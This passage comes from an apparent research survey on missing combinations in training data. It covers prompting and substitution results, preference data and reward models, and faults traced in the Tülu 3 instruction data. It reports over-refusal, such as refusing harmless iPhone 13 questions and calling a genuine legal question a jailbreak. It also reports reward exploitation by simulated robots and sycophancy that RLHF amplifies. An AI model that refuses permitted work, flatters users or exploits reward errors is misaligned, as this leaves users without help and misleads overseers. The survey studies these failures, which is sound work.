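Large language models later did far better, at least when researchers prompted them rather than trained them. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues reported at least 99% accuracy on every division of SCAN from a GPT-3 model that was given 14 worked examples and broke each command into parts before answering. Andrew Drozdov and colleagues used a similar method to set a record on CFQ with 1% of the usual training data.

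*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues on translating sentences into formal queries. Larger models did better when they learned from examples in the prompt, but when fine-tuned, they did no better than smaller models or did worse. Smaller fine-tuned models still beat the larger prompted ones.

### Which unseen inputs a model can reach by substitution

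The simplest account of how a model might fill a gap is that it swaps parts of inputs that have behaved alike. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes what this method can and can't achieve.

Suppose each request has a topic, a purpose and a language. The topic and purpose together determine whether the request is harmful, and the response depends on the language and whether the request is harmful.

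| Topic and purpose | English | Spanish | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking, for a party | answer | answer | answer |
| Chemistry, for homework | answer | answer | no examples |
| Chemistry, for a weapon | refuse | no examples | no examples |

Baking for a party and chemistry for homework get the same response in two shared contexts, English and Spanish, and never get different ones. Chang and colleagues call such fragments functionally equivalent, with $k = 2$ being the number of shared contexts. A model can substitute one for the other, so Welsh chemistry homework counts as covered even though the data has no examples of it.

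The Welsh request about a weapon is not covered, because no other row behaves like the weapon row. If the developer added a row for picking locks to commit a burglary, with refusals in English and Welsh, the two harmful rows would share one context, English. The Welsh weapon request would then be covered at $k = 1$, even though the training data would still contain no example of it. In general, an input is covered if a chain of such substitutions connects it to a training example.

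To test this, the team trained GPT-2 models from scratch on random lookup tables, so that only substitution could help. Each input had three tokens. The first two determined a hidden intermediate value, which combined with the third token to determine the answer. With 50 possible tokens, accuracy on unseen inputs was higher and improved sooner for inputs with more shared contexts. For inputs that substitution couldn't reach, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training continued.

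Their main theorem gives the amount of data needed. If there are $n$ possible tokens and the model requires $k$ shared contexts before it makes a substitution, then a random training set of about

$$N \approx n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

examples is enough to get every reachable combination right. When $k$ is at least 2, there are tasks for which a smaller set fails.

A rough calculation gives the same formula. The $n^2$ possible pairs of opening tokens map to $n$ hidden values, so about $n$ pairs share each value. If the training set has $N$ of the $n^3$ possible inputs, two pairs with the same value have about $N^2/n^5$ contexts in common. When that number is small, the chance that they have $k$ in common is roughly $(N^2/n^5)^k$. Each pair has about $n$ possible partners and must share $k$ contexts with at least one of them, so this chance must be at least $1/n$. Solving for $N$ gives the exponent.

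With 50 tokens and 5,000 examples, two pairs with the same hidden value share an average of 0.08 contexts, which gives each pair about four partners. That should be enough at $k = 1$, and Chang and colleagues found that 5,000 examples covered every test input at this level. But GPT-2 needed about 20,000 examples to answer them all correctly, so a single shared context was not enough evidence for it.

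As the team increased the number of tokens, the data requirement grew as $n^{2.26}$, very close to the theorem's exponent of 2.25 for $k = 2$. Doubling the tokens multiplies the examples needed by about 4.8 and the possible inputs by 8, so a developer must collect a smaller share of the combinations but many more of them.

Substitution fails when one attribute affects the answer in two ways. Suppose the topic helps determine both whether a request is harmful and which helpline the response should mention. Two equally harmful requests on different topics are then not interchangeable. In the experiments, GPT-2 did not fully learn tasks with this structure under ordinary training, even with nearly every possible combination in the data. Training it to write out the intermediate value reduced the data needed but did not remove the problem. Attributes of real requests often affect the answer in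 two ways like this, although a language model can also use the meanings of words, which the random tables excluded.

### Empty cells that need nothing new, and filled ones that teach nothing

A missing combination may require only behaviour the model has already learned from another combination. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small models to apply sequences of operations to strings, such as sorting the letters and keeping only the vowels, then tested them on new sequences. Different sequences can have the same overall effect. Models trained to give only the final result got 70% of the answers right when the training data contained an equivalent for every test sequence, but 4% when it contained no equivalents. Models trained to write out each step did much better on new sequences.

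The team found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of real programs. Its accuracy improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other implementations of the tested functions, and only slightly when it didn't.

A count of combinations treats these cases alike, but an empty cell is less worrying if the right response is the same as in neighbouring cells than if it differs. A harmful request should be refused in any language, which may be why Neuwinger and colleagues' refusal training carried over to new languages in smaller models.

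The opposite problem occurs when the training data includes a combination but the examples don't require it. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write short programs that transform grids of coloured squares, given three before-and-after examples. The training data had 450 one-step programs and 100 two-step ones. Some two-step programs have a one-step equivalent. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Even when a program needs two steps, the three example grids may be so symmetrical that one step would produce the same results.

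The table shows the share of new two-step tasks that the model solved in at least one of 64 attempts. The top-left number excludes one failed training run.

| Two-step training programs | Example grids chosen to rule out one-step answers | Ordinary grids |
|---|---|---|
| Really need two steps | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Have a one-step equivalent | 0.6% | 0.1% |

A count would show 100 two-step examples in all four cases. Similarly, if every harmful Welsh request in the training data also contains an obviously violent word, the model could learn to refuse requests with such words without learning to recognize harmful intent in Welsh.

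Later reinforcement learning did not make up for this. A model that had seen only one-step programs still had a success rate of 1% or less on two-step tasks. With a model that had learned from 100 good two-step examples, reinforcement learning made correct answers slightly more frequent but did not extend the range of tasks the model could solve. Ma and Anand note that other researchers have found larger gains from reinforcement learning on simpler tasks, so this result may depend on the kind of problem.

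### More data or more varied data

Researchers disagree about whether larger datasets and models will make missing combinations less of a problem. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) argue that more data helps only if it adds variety. They trained image classifiers to recognize two attributes at once, such as colour and shape. Even with four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. When the training data included more than three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% for most datasets.

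With enough variety, the model's internal representation of a red square also became close to the sum of a part for "red" and a part for "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that if representations add exactly this way, and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per attribute value are enough to classify all the others. Large pretrained image models only partly had this structure, and their accuracy on unseen combinations was better than chance but far from perfect.

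Redhardt and colleagues trained standard neural networks on tasks built by combining a few modules from a larger set. Larger networks trained on more tasks could do held-out tasks almost perfectly, and the number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They also proved that a network can approximate every task in such a family with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, while memorizing every combination would take exponentially more capacity. However, these results require training tasks that sufficiently cover the range of possible tasks.

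Much of the disagreement is about what "scale" means. Uselis and colleagues added images of the same combinations, while Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations, which the first group would call diversity. Both results support collecting more combinations.

The effect of model size is less settled. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks consistently did better when they had enough data. Chang and colleagues found that the growth in data requirements stayed the same for GPT-2 models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In Ma and Anand's experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 100 two-step examples solved 17.0% of the new tasks. Using a model eight times as large raised this to 25.4%, while training the small model on 250 examples raised it to 29.6%. These are single training runs, but they suggest that a developer with a known gap should write examples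 for it before paying for a larger model.

The share of combinations in the data can be a poor guide to how many more to collect. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* reports that performance on unseen combinations of colour and shape depended on how many colours each shape appeared with. The image generators drew about 40% of the unseen combinations correctly with two colours per shape, between 59% and 100% with four, and always 100% with six or more. A quarter of the combinations means two colours per shape if there are eight colours, but four if there are 16, so the same share can lead to very different results. For text, a developer might count how many topics each language appears with.

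Variety did not always help. When the attributes were shape and number of objects, generators trained on three quarters of the combinations still got the shape right only 10.0% of the time on the rest. In most of these images, touching objects merged into one.

### Choosing combinations for a robot

Even if variety matters, a developer with a limited budget must choose which combinations to include. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* tests this with a simulated robot arm that puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, for a total of 64 possible tasks. The researchers trained policies on different numbers of tasks but kept the total number of demonstrations fixed. Every training set included all the objects, containers and buttons.

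| Tasks in training | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 82.3% |

Seeing each individual instruction in training was therefore far from enough. For a given number of training tasks, the policies generally did better on an unseen task if more of its three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button) had occurred in training. Policies trained on a covering array of 16 tasks, which included every pair exactly once, succeeded 78.2% of the time on the other 48 tasks. Policies trained on all 64 tasks succeeded 78.6% of the time overall. When demonstrations were scarce, the 16-task set did better than the full set because the policy saw each task more often.

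The team also compared this structured set with random sets containing the same number of demonstrations. They took policies trained on only four or six tasks and fine-tuned them on 16 or 32 more demonstrations. In both cases, the structured set led to higher success on unseen tasks. With 32 demonstrations, the random sets contained twice as many different tasks as the structured set, so variety alone does not explain the advantage.

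In another experiment, fine-tuning a policy trained on four tasks with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised its success rate from 0.4% to 54.7% on the tasks missing from its original training. The same fine-tuning sometimes worsened policies originally trained on the structured set, perhaps because they overfitted to so few demonstrations.

A policy trained on human demonstrations did no worse on new combinations, but it succeeded so rarely overall that this is weak evidence of generalization. In a task with 27 combinations, it was trained on nine and succeeded 11.7% of the time on those and 13.0% on the other 18.

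The last experiment introduced an interaction between two steps. The robot had to put two objects into different containers, and its instructions named both objects but only the second container, so the right place for the first object depended on the later instruction. The researchers kept the number of training tasks at 12 but reduced the number of pairs of first object and second container from 12 to 9, 6 and then 4. With fewer pairs, the robot succeeded less often on new tasks and more often put the first object into the container meant for the second. A policy that received only the instruction for its current step could not learn to avoid this mistake, however much data it was trained on, because the first instruction did not name the container to keep free.

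## Preference data and reward models

A reward model's scores guide later training, so a combination missing from its preference pairs can change how the finished model writes. These gaps are harder to count than gaps in instruction data because they depend on how the two responses in a pair differ.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and assumes that the probability of someone preferring $y$ to $y'$ is

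$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^\ell)\big)$$

where $y^w$ is the response that won and $y^\ell$ the one that lost. DPO uses the same formula, but its score for a response depends on how much more likely the language model is to write it than before training.

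Suppose a response's score is $a z_1 + b z_2$, where $z_1$ is 1 if the response is truthful and $z_2$ is 1 if it follows the instructions. Its lead over another response is then

$$a(z_1 - z_1') + b(z_2 - z_2')$$

Suppose a reward model adds $a$ to a response's score if it is truthful and $b$ if it follows the instructions. If the two qualities always occur together in the preference data, the difference in score between two responses depends only on $a + b$. Weights of 1 and 3 then fit the data exactly as well as 4 and 0, or −2 and 6. But when a truthful response that ignores the instructions is compared with a false one that follows them, the truthful response's score minus the false one's is −2, 4 and −8 respectively. Collecting more pairs of the same kind cannot show which weights are right.

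Counting the qualities of single responses can miss this problem, so developers have to count the differences within pairs. A dataset might contain all four combinations of truthfulness and instruction-following. But if every pair compares a response that has both qualities with one that has neither, or compares two responses with the same combination, no pair separates truthfulness from instruction-following.

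### Preferences as effects of hidden features

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats each pair of responses like a treatment in a drug trial and the labeller's choice like the outcome. The aim is to predict the choice for pairs that nobody has labelled. Since almost every text is unique, this is possible only if texts affect people through a smaller number of hidden features. Some are features of the prompt ($z^X$), such as its topic or type of task, and others are features of the response ($z^T$), such as its correctness, style or length.

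*Latent sufficiency* is the assumption that these features include everything about the text that affects the reward. *Latent positivity* is the assumption that every combination of them can occur in the data:

$$0 < P(Z^X = z^X,\ Z^T = z^T,\ Z'^T = z'^T) < 1$$

for all values of the prompt's features and of both responses' features. The argument also needs two standard assumptions from causal inference. The recorded choice must be the one the labeller would make about that pair, and nothing unmeasured may influence both which pairs people see and how they choose.

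Under these four assumptions, their second proposition states that

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid Z^X = z^X,\ Z^T = z^T,\ Z'^T = z'^T]$$

where $L$ is 1 if the labeller prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise. We can therefore predict the choice for an unseen pair by averaging the choices for seen pairs with the same features, even if the wording is entirely different.

Latent positivity is hard to satisfy because the number of combinations grows quickly. With four topics and three yes-or-no qualities, a response can have one of eight profiles, so there are 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 combinations of a topic and two profiles. With ten qualities, there are over four million. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. For example, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, comparing A with B and B with C is enough to work out how A compares with C. Seven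 well-chosen comparisons can then link all eight profiles, so 28 are enough for four topics, given enough labels for each comparison. The reward model may therefore be wrong when a combination is missing, but a missing combination doesn't prove that it will be.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so anything the prompt's topic adds to both scores cancels out. The topic can affect preferences only by interacting with the response, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that it usually does. In their example, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. If the summaries in a dataset never differ in length, the reward model can learn about length only from preferences in other tasks. Such gaps can arise unintentionally. For example, questions about work tend to get formal responses, so few pairs show whether people would prefer an informal one.

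### What correlated qualities cost

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated several models' responses to each prompt, to test the effect of correlated qualities. They defined the true reward as $\frac{1}{4}z_1 + \frac{3}{4}z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following on a scale from 0 to 5. This reward determined which response won each pair. They trained the reward models on the texts and the winners, but not the ratings.

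The researchers drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs, each with a different correlation between the difference in truthfulness and the difference in instruction-following. They tested each model on two sets of unseen pairs, one with the same correlation as its training data and one with only conflicting pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed the instructions better. The second set therefore had a correlation of −0.8. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

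| Training correlation | Ordinary unseen pairs | Conflicting pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 points |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 points |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 points |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 points |

Random guessing would score 50%, so at a correlation of 0.9 the model had learned little about conflicting pairs. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs was nearly as high as with no correlation, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

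Conflicting pairs were harder even when the training correlation was zero, so the correlation doesn't explain all of the difference. In those pairs the two ratings pull the reward in opposite directions, which probably leaves a smaller gap in reward to detect. But the difference doubled as the correlation rose, which is good evidence that the correlation itself does harm.

Across all of UltraFeedback, ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following correlate at 0.63, close to the level at which accuracy on conflicting pairs was 59.7% in the experiment. The two correlations are only roughly comparable because the experiment controlled correlations between differences within pairs. A correlation between ratings across a dataset can also reflect hard prompts, which lower both ratings for every response.

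### How many pairs separate two qualities

A simple calculation shows how quickly correlation uses up the informative cases. Take two yes-or-no qualities, each present half the time. Their correlation $r$ equals the share of cases where they agree minus the share where they disagree. If they disagree in a share $d$ of cases, then $r = (1-d) - d$, so

$$d = \frac{1-r}{2}$$

This is a simplification because real ratings are graded. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the share as $\frac{1}{2} - \arcsin(r)/\pi$ for graded differences that follow a normal distribution. The table applies both formulas to 10,000 cases.

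| Correlation | Disagreements, yes-or-no qualities | Disagreements, graded differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.63 | 1,850 | about 2,830 |
| 0.9 | 500 | about 1,440 |
| 0.99 | 50 | about 450 |

Graded ratings produce more disagreements, but many of them are slight and reveal little about which quality people value more.

With a minimum of 30 examples, none of these numbers would count as a gap. By the formula for graded differences, roughly 2,200 of the 15,000 training pairs were conflicting when the correlation was 0.9, but the reward model still did poorly on such pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their experiment doesn't strictly violate latent positivity and that unlimited data would solve the problem. A search for empty or nearly empty cells would therefore have missed this problem, which measuring the correlation would have revealed.

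### When the goal depends on the prompt

In their other experiment, some attribute combinations really are missing. HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, has one part in which labellers chose the more helpful response and another in which they chose the more harmless one. The two parts also contain different kinds of prompts, so the original data has no labels for which response to a harmful request is more helpful, or which response to an ordinary request is more harmless.

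Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset with synthetic labels that other researchers had added for these missing combinations. They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 pairs, with the labeller's goal as an input, and varied how often that goal matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched, as in the original data, all three models were highly accurate on matched combinations but scored just under 55% on mismatched ones. Accuracy on the mismatched combinations improved as their share of the training data grew.

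A model with a separate output for each goal did better than one that took the goal as an extra input, and discouraging the model from encoding the type of prompt helped further. Neither change was enough when the model had seen no mismatched examples. This result supports counting missing combinations more clearly than the UltraFeedback result does, because a table of goal by prompt type would have shown two empty cells before training. The test's main weakness is its synthetic labels, since it shows disagreement with those labels rather than with people.

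### High accuracy and failed robots

Earlier work on simulated robots examined the effects of training on a reward with such an error. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) learned rewards from 52,326 preferences per task, trained robots to maximize those rewards, and compared them with robots trained on the true reward.

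| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so a spoon that was further back was usually also closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving back, and the robot learned to bring the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The data lacked the combination of a spoon that had gone too far back and a low score.

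The test pairs came from the same kinds of movements as the training pairs, so they had the same gap. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing robot than for one trained on the true reward, so poor optimization did not cause the failure. The failing robot had learned movements that the reward model scored highly but nobody had compared. The argument about test accuracy applies equally to reward models for text, although text is far more varied than a robot's position.

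### Length, lists and jargon

Reward models for text often score a response higher than its content deserves because of its form. If missing or unbalanced pairs cause this, the imbalance in the data should predict the trained model's bias.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how people and reward models respond to length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then compared people's choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection. They also examined 2,500 examples from that collection.

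When only one response in a training pair was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The skew predicted the direction of both biases but not how harmful they were. The reward models' choices on structure conflicted with the human majority in only 12.6% of the new pairs, because people liked structure too. On jargon, where the training skew was much smaller, they conflicted in more than half. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

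Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*, testing models on pairs of responses that were identical except for one feature, such as bold text. The reward model FsfairX favoured bold text, lists, links and an affirmative tone but not emojis or exclamation marks, and the researchers found this consistent with its training data. The preferences of Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, matched its training data less closely. It favoured exclamation marks 72% of the time, although they were slightly rarer in the winning training responses (22.5%) than in the losing ones (24.0%).

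Zhang and colleagues also ran a more informative controlled experiment. They removed every example with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, then added a few pairs in which the formatted response was always labelled better than the same response without formatting. The table shows how often the trained reward model scored the formatted version higher in tests, where 50% would be neutral.

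| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Favoured lists | Favoured bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

With no lists in the training data, the reward model was almost neutral about them. Adding even the smallest number of pairs with lists, at most about 100, created a strong bias. A count of attribute combinations would have shown an improvement because the data now included lists, even though the reward model had become worse. When a format should not affect the reward, leaving a combination out of the data can be safer than adding examples that all favor the same format.

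To reduce biases in reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response showed a given bias, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing response to add it, and trained the models further on the new pairs. Average conflict with human judgements fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon. But conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which they attribute to overcorrection. The biased response always loses in the new pairs, and it was already the worse response before the bias was added. Human-labelled pairs that differ only in the feature would be better evidence of how much that feature should count.

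### Flattery and the limits of blaming preferences

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when the user is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a mild bias among labellers can become a strong one in the trained model. In their analysis, ideal training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the strength of training.

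Suppose labellers choose an agreeing response over a correcting one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives agreement a reward lead of $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. If every agreeing response has this lead, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^\beta$. A model that originally endorsed a false claim 20% of the time would do so 27% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 5$. If the original model never endorsed the claim, the probability would stay at zero. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that such reward gaps were common.

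Using an AI labeller with written principles does not necessarily prevent the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that a Gemma model expressed under a constitution written for Claude. The reward model gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it.

The bias toward agreeing with users also depends on the subject. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models that had identified the right answer switched to a user's wrong suggestion. One 8-billion-parameter Skywork model switched on 51.0% of maths questions but only 11.7% of PlausibleQA questions. Removing the internal direction associated with agreement usually helped, but it raised one model's rate on maths from 75.6% to 88.7%. A developer who measured this bias only across all subjects together would miss these differences.

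However, most sycophancy may begin before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After instruction tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

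These results are compatible with the account by Shapira and colleagues, which describes when preference training will increase sycophancy but doesn't imply that it always will. All three families used DPO or a related method, so the results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. Even so, much of the cause of sycophancy probably lies outside the preference pairs.

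### Removing one bias can strengthen another

If length and confidence tend to occur together in high-scoring responses, penalizing length may lead a model to rely more on confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) reports this effect in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with reinforcement learning. Without a length penalty, the model's accuracy and expressed confidence stayed at their original levels. With the penalty, its responses became shorter, as intended, but it became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

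Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful repair of the reward from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the test includes the true reward of every response. A model trained against the repaired reward writes different responses from those in the test set, and the new bias may appear only in the model's responses. They recommend training against the repaired reward, or using it to select the best of several responses, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together in the resulting responses.

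### Policy coverage

Research on preference training has its own meaning of "coverage", which concerns this difference between the responses in a dataset and those the trained model writes. A *policy* is a model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. *Policy coverage* measures how well the responses in a dataset cover those a policy would produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use the largest ratio between the two probabilities:

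$$C = \max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\mu$ is the source of the dataset's responses and $x$ ranges over the prompts that occur. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use the average of this ratio over the policy's own responses. In both versions, a lower number means better coverage.

Suppose 90% of the dataset's responses to a prompt are short and 10% are long, while the trained model would write each kind half the time. Dividing the model's frequencies by the dataset's gives ratios of 0.56 for short responses and 5 for long ones, so the maximum is 5 and the average is 2.8. If the model also wrote poems, which the source never produced, both measures would be infinite. In an error bound that Huang and colleagues cite for training on a fixed dataset, doubling the average ratio quadruples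 the data needed to guarantee the same result.

Song and colleagues used the maximum ratio to compare offline training, which uses only a fixed set of responses, with online training, in which the model writes new responses and a reward model scores them. They prove that DPO, an offline method, needs *global coverage*, a limit on the ratio for every possible policy. Online reinforcement learning needs only *local coverage*, a limit for policies close to the original model.

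The proof uses an example with three possible responses, of which the original model writes only two. The DPO loss has no term for the third, so a policy can fit the other two almost perfectly and still give the third some probability, however bad it is. Online training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, calculated on responses the current model writes. The penalty grows with the ratio of the current model's probability for a response to the original model's, so it has no upper limit for a response the original would never write. Real language models give every text some probability, so the ratio is enormous rather than infinite. Adding such a penalty to DPO for a 1.4-billion-parameter summarization model raised its win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% and kept it much closer to the original model.

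Online training does not fix errors in the reward model, though. The theorem for online training assumes that the learned reward is accurate on average for the original model's responses. If that reward is wrong about a rare combination, the model may learn to exploit the error during online training, as the feeding robot did.

New preference labels can help with this. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study a form of DPO that collects labels on the current model's responses in each round. They prove that, with large enough batches, each update improves the coverage of the next round's data, while an offline learner remains limited by the coverage of its original data. The proof assumes that the labels reflect true preferences, so the method would not correct a labeller's bias towards flattery.

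Kim and colleagues also define coverage through features, which brings the two meanings closer together. Their measure compares how much each combination of features varies under the target policy and under the source of the data. For two balanced yes-or-no qualities that are independent under the target policy but have correlation $r$ in the data, the measure equals $1/(1-r)$, which is 2.7 at a correlation of 0.63 and 10 at 0.9. If the qualities always occur together in the data, the measure is infinite, and the Bradley–Terry model likewise cannot separate their effects.

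A dataset can still score well on one kind of coverage and badly on the other. Policy coverage is measured only on prompts that occur, so a dataset with no Welsh prompts can have excellent policy coverage if its English responses resemble what the model writes. Combinatorial coverage would show the missing language. A developer could also fill every combination of topic, language and desired response with text from an older model. Combinatorial coverage would then be 100%, but policy coverage would be very poor if the new model writes in a way the older one almost never did.

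## Instruction-tuning data

Unlike preference data, where a gap depends on how two responses differ, instruction-tuning data has one answer for each prompt. A table of prompt attributes by response attributes therefore shows which kinds of prompt always get the same kind of answer. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray and colleagues linked faults in the Tülu 3 models to groups of training examples with this pattern, and in two cases changed the examples to see whether the fault went away.

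They could do this because the Allen Institute released its models, code and data together, as Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe in *Tülu 3*. The institute selected the 0.94 million instruction examples from more than 23 million candidate prompts, according to Djuhera and colleagues. Murray and colleagues traced bad answers back to the data behind them. Their two tools, SURF and TURF, do not list gaps in the data or predict their effects.

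### Searching for bad answers

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) looks for prompts that produce a chosen fault. Someone first writes a rubric describing the fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. The search draws on a list of attributes that a language model extracted from the Tülu 3 prompts, and repeats four steps:

1. Sample up to five attributes, such as "The query is about cars".
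2. Have a language model write a prompt with all of them.
3. Give the prompt to the model under test, and have a judge model score the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts so far, and make their attributes more likely in the next round.

A round typically has 360 prompts. The weight of attribute $a$ in the next round is

$$w(a) = \sum_{j\,:\,a \in A_j} s_j$$

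where $s_j$ is the score of kept prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of attributes used to write it. Suppose the search has kept a yes-or-no question about history that scored 90 and a yes-or-no question about physics that scored 80. "Yes-or-no question" then has a weight of 170, "history" 90 and "physics" 80, so the next round will have more yes-or-no questions. The team usually ran 15 searches in parallel, because each one settled on different attributes.

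Scores above 70 mark clear failures. For example, when asked about Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law, one model replied that it was "a fabricated jailbreak attempt", and the reply scored 91.

Each weight applies to a single attribute. If a fault occurs only when two attributes appear together, both gain weight, but the search does not check whether either alone would have been enough. It also can't sample an attribute that never occurs in the Tülu 3 prompts.

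### Tracing an answer to its training data

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) needs the training data. A language model lists ten attributes of each training prompt and ten of each response. TURF then groups the 9.4 million prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same attribute.

One judge model lists ten attributes of a bad answer without access to the rubric, and a second judge picks the three most responsible for the fault. The team split the job because a single judge given the rubric tended to repeat it, with descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions". For each of the three attributes, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how many of the matching prompts fall in each cluster. The likely trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt with the highest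 count.

For example, when asked to explain mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, a model gave a long answer with code. Among the 1,000 matches, 847 had prompts that mentioned a programming concept, 312 mentioned Python and 3 were in Korean. The model had apparently learned to answer programming questions with code, even when the user asked for none.

TURF doesn't compare these counts with how common each attribute is in the whole dataset, so an attribute found in 80% of all prompts would get about 800 hits by chance. The counts also give the share of code answers that followed a programming prompt, whereas what the model learns is closer to the share of programming prompts that got code. A high count is therefore a reason to investigate further by changing the data.

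### Learning to deny true inventions

The clearest missing combination in the Tülu 3 data involves CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them credit a person with something they didn't invent, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the answers say that the person did not invent it. Too few examples pair a question of the same form about something the person did invent with a normal answer.

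As a result, Tülu 3 also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. A model that denies the claim in every question of this form fits the 250 examples as well as one that checks whether the claim is true, just as a classifier that detects snow fits the wolf photographs as well as one that detects wolves.

Murray and colleagues tested what caused models to deny true inventions by varying the numbers of rejected false claims and accepted true ones in the training data. Removing the rejections reduced these denials, as did adding true cases. Every version still rejected over 90% of false claims, which is what the examples were meant to teach.

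The rest of CoCoNot also contributed to the models' denials of true inventions. The models made fewer of these denials when the team left it out and varied only the invention questions. Filling the gap for inventions would therefore not necessarily remove a general tendency to contradict people, which comes from many other prompts.

Tülu 3 also denied true inventions less often when the team put example exchanges before the question, even when the examples were themselves rejections. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the short question by itself but not the same question with earlier text. Someone who tested the model only in long conversations could miss much of the problem.

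Very few examples can be enough to cause misgeneralization. Tülu 3's training data has several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, apparently meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but the model learned to refuse many kinds of harmless questions about the phone instead. Only 220 prompts teach the model that the Allen Institute made it, but it sometimes says that the institute also made other companies' models. A tagging system that drops rare tags, as InsTag does, could easily discard "iPhone 13" before anyone counted it.

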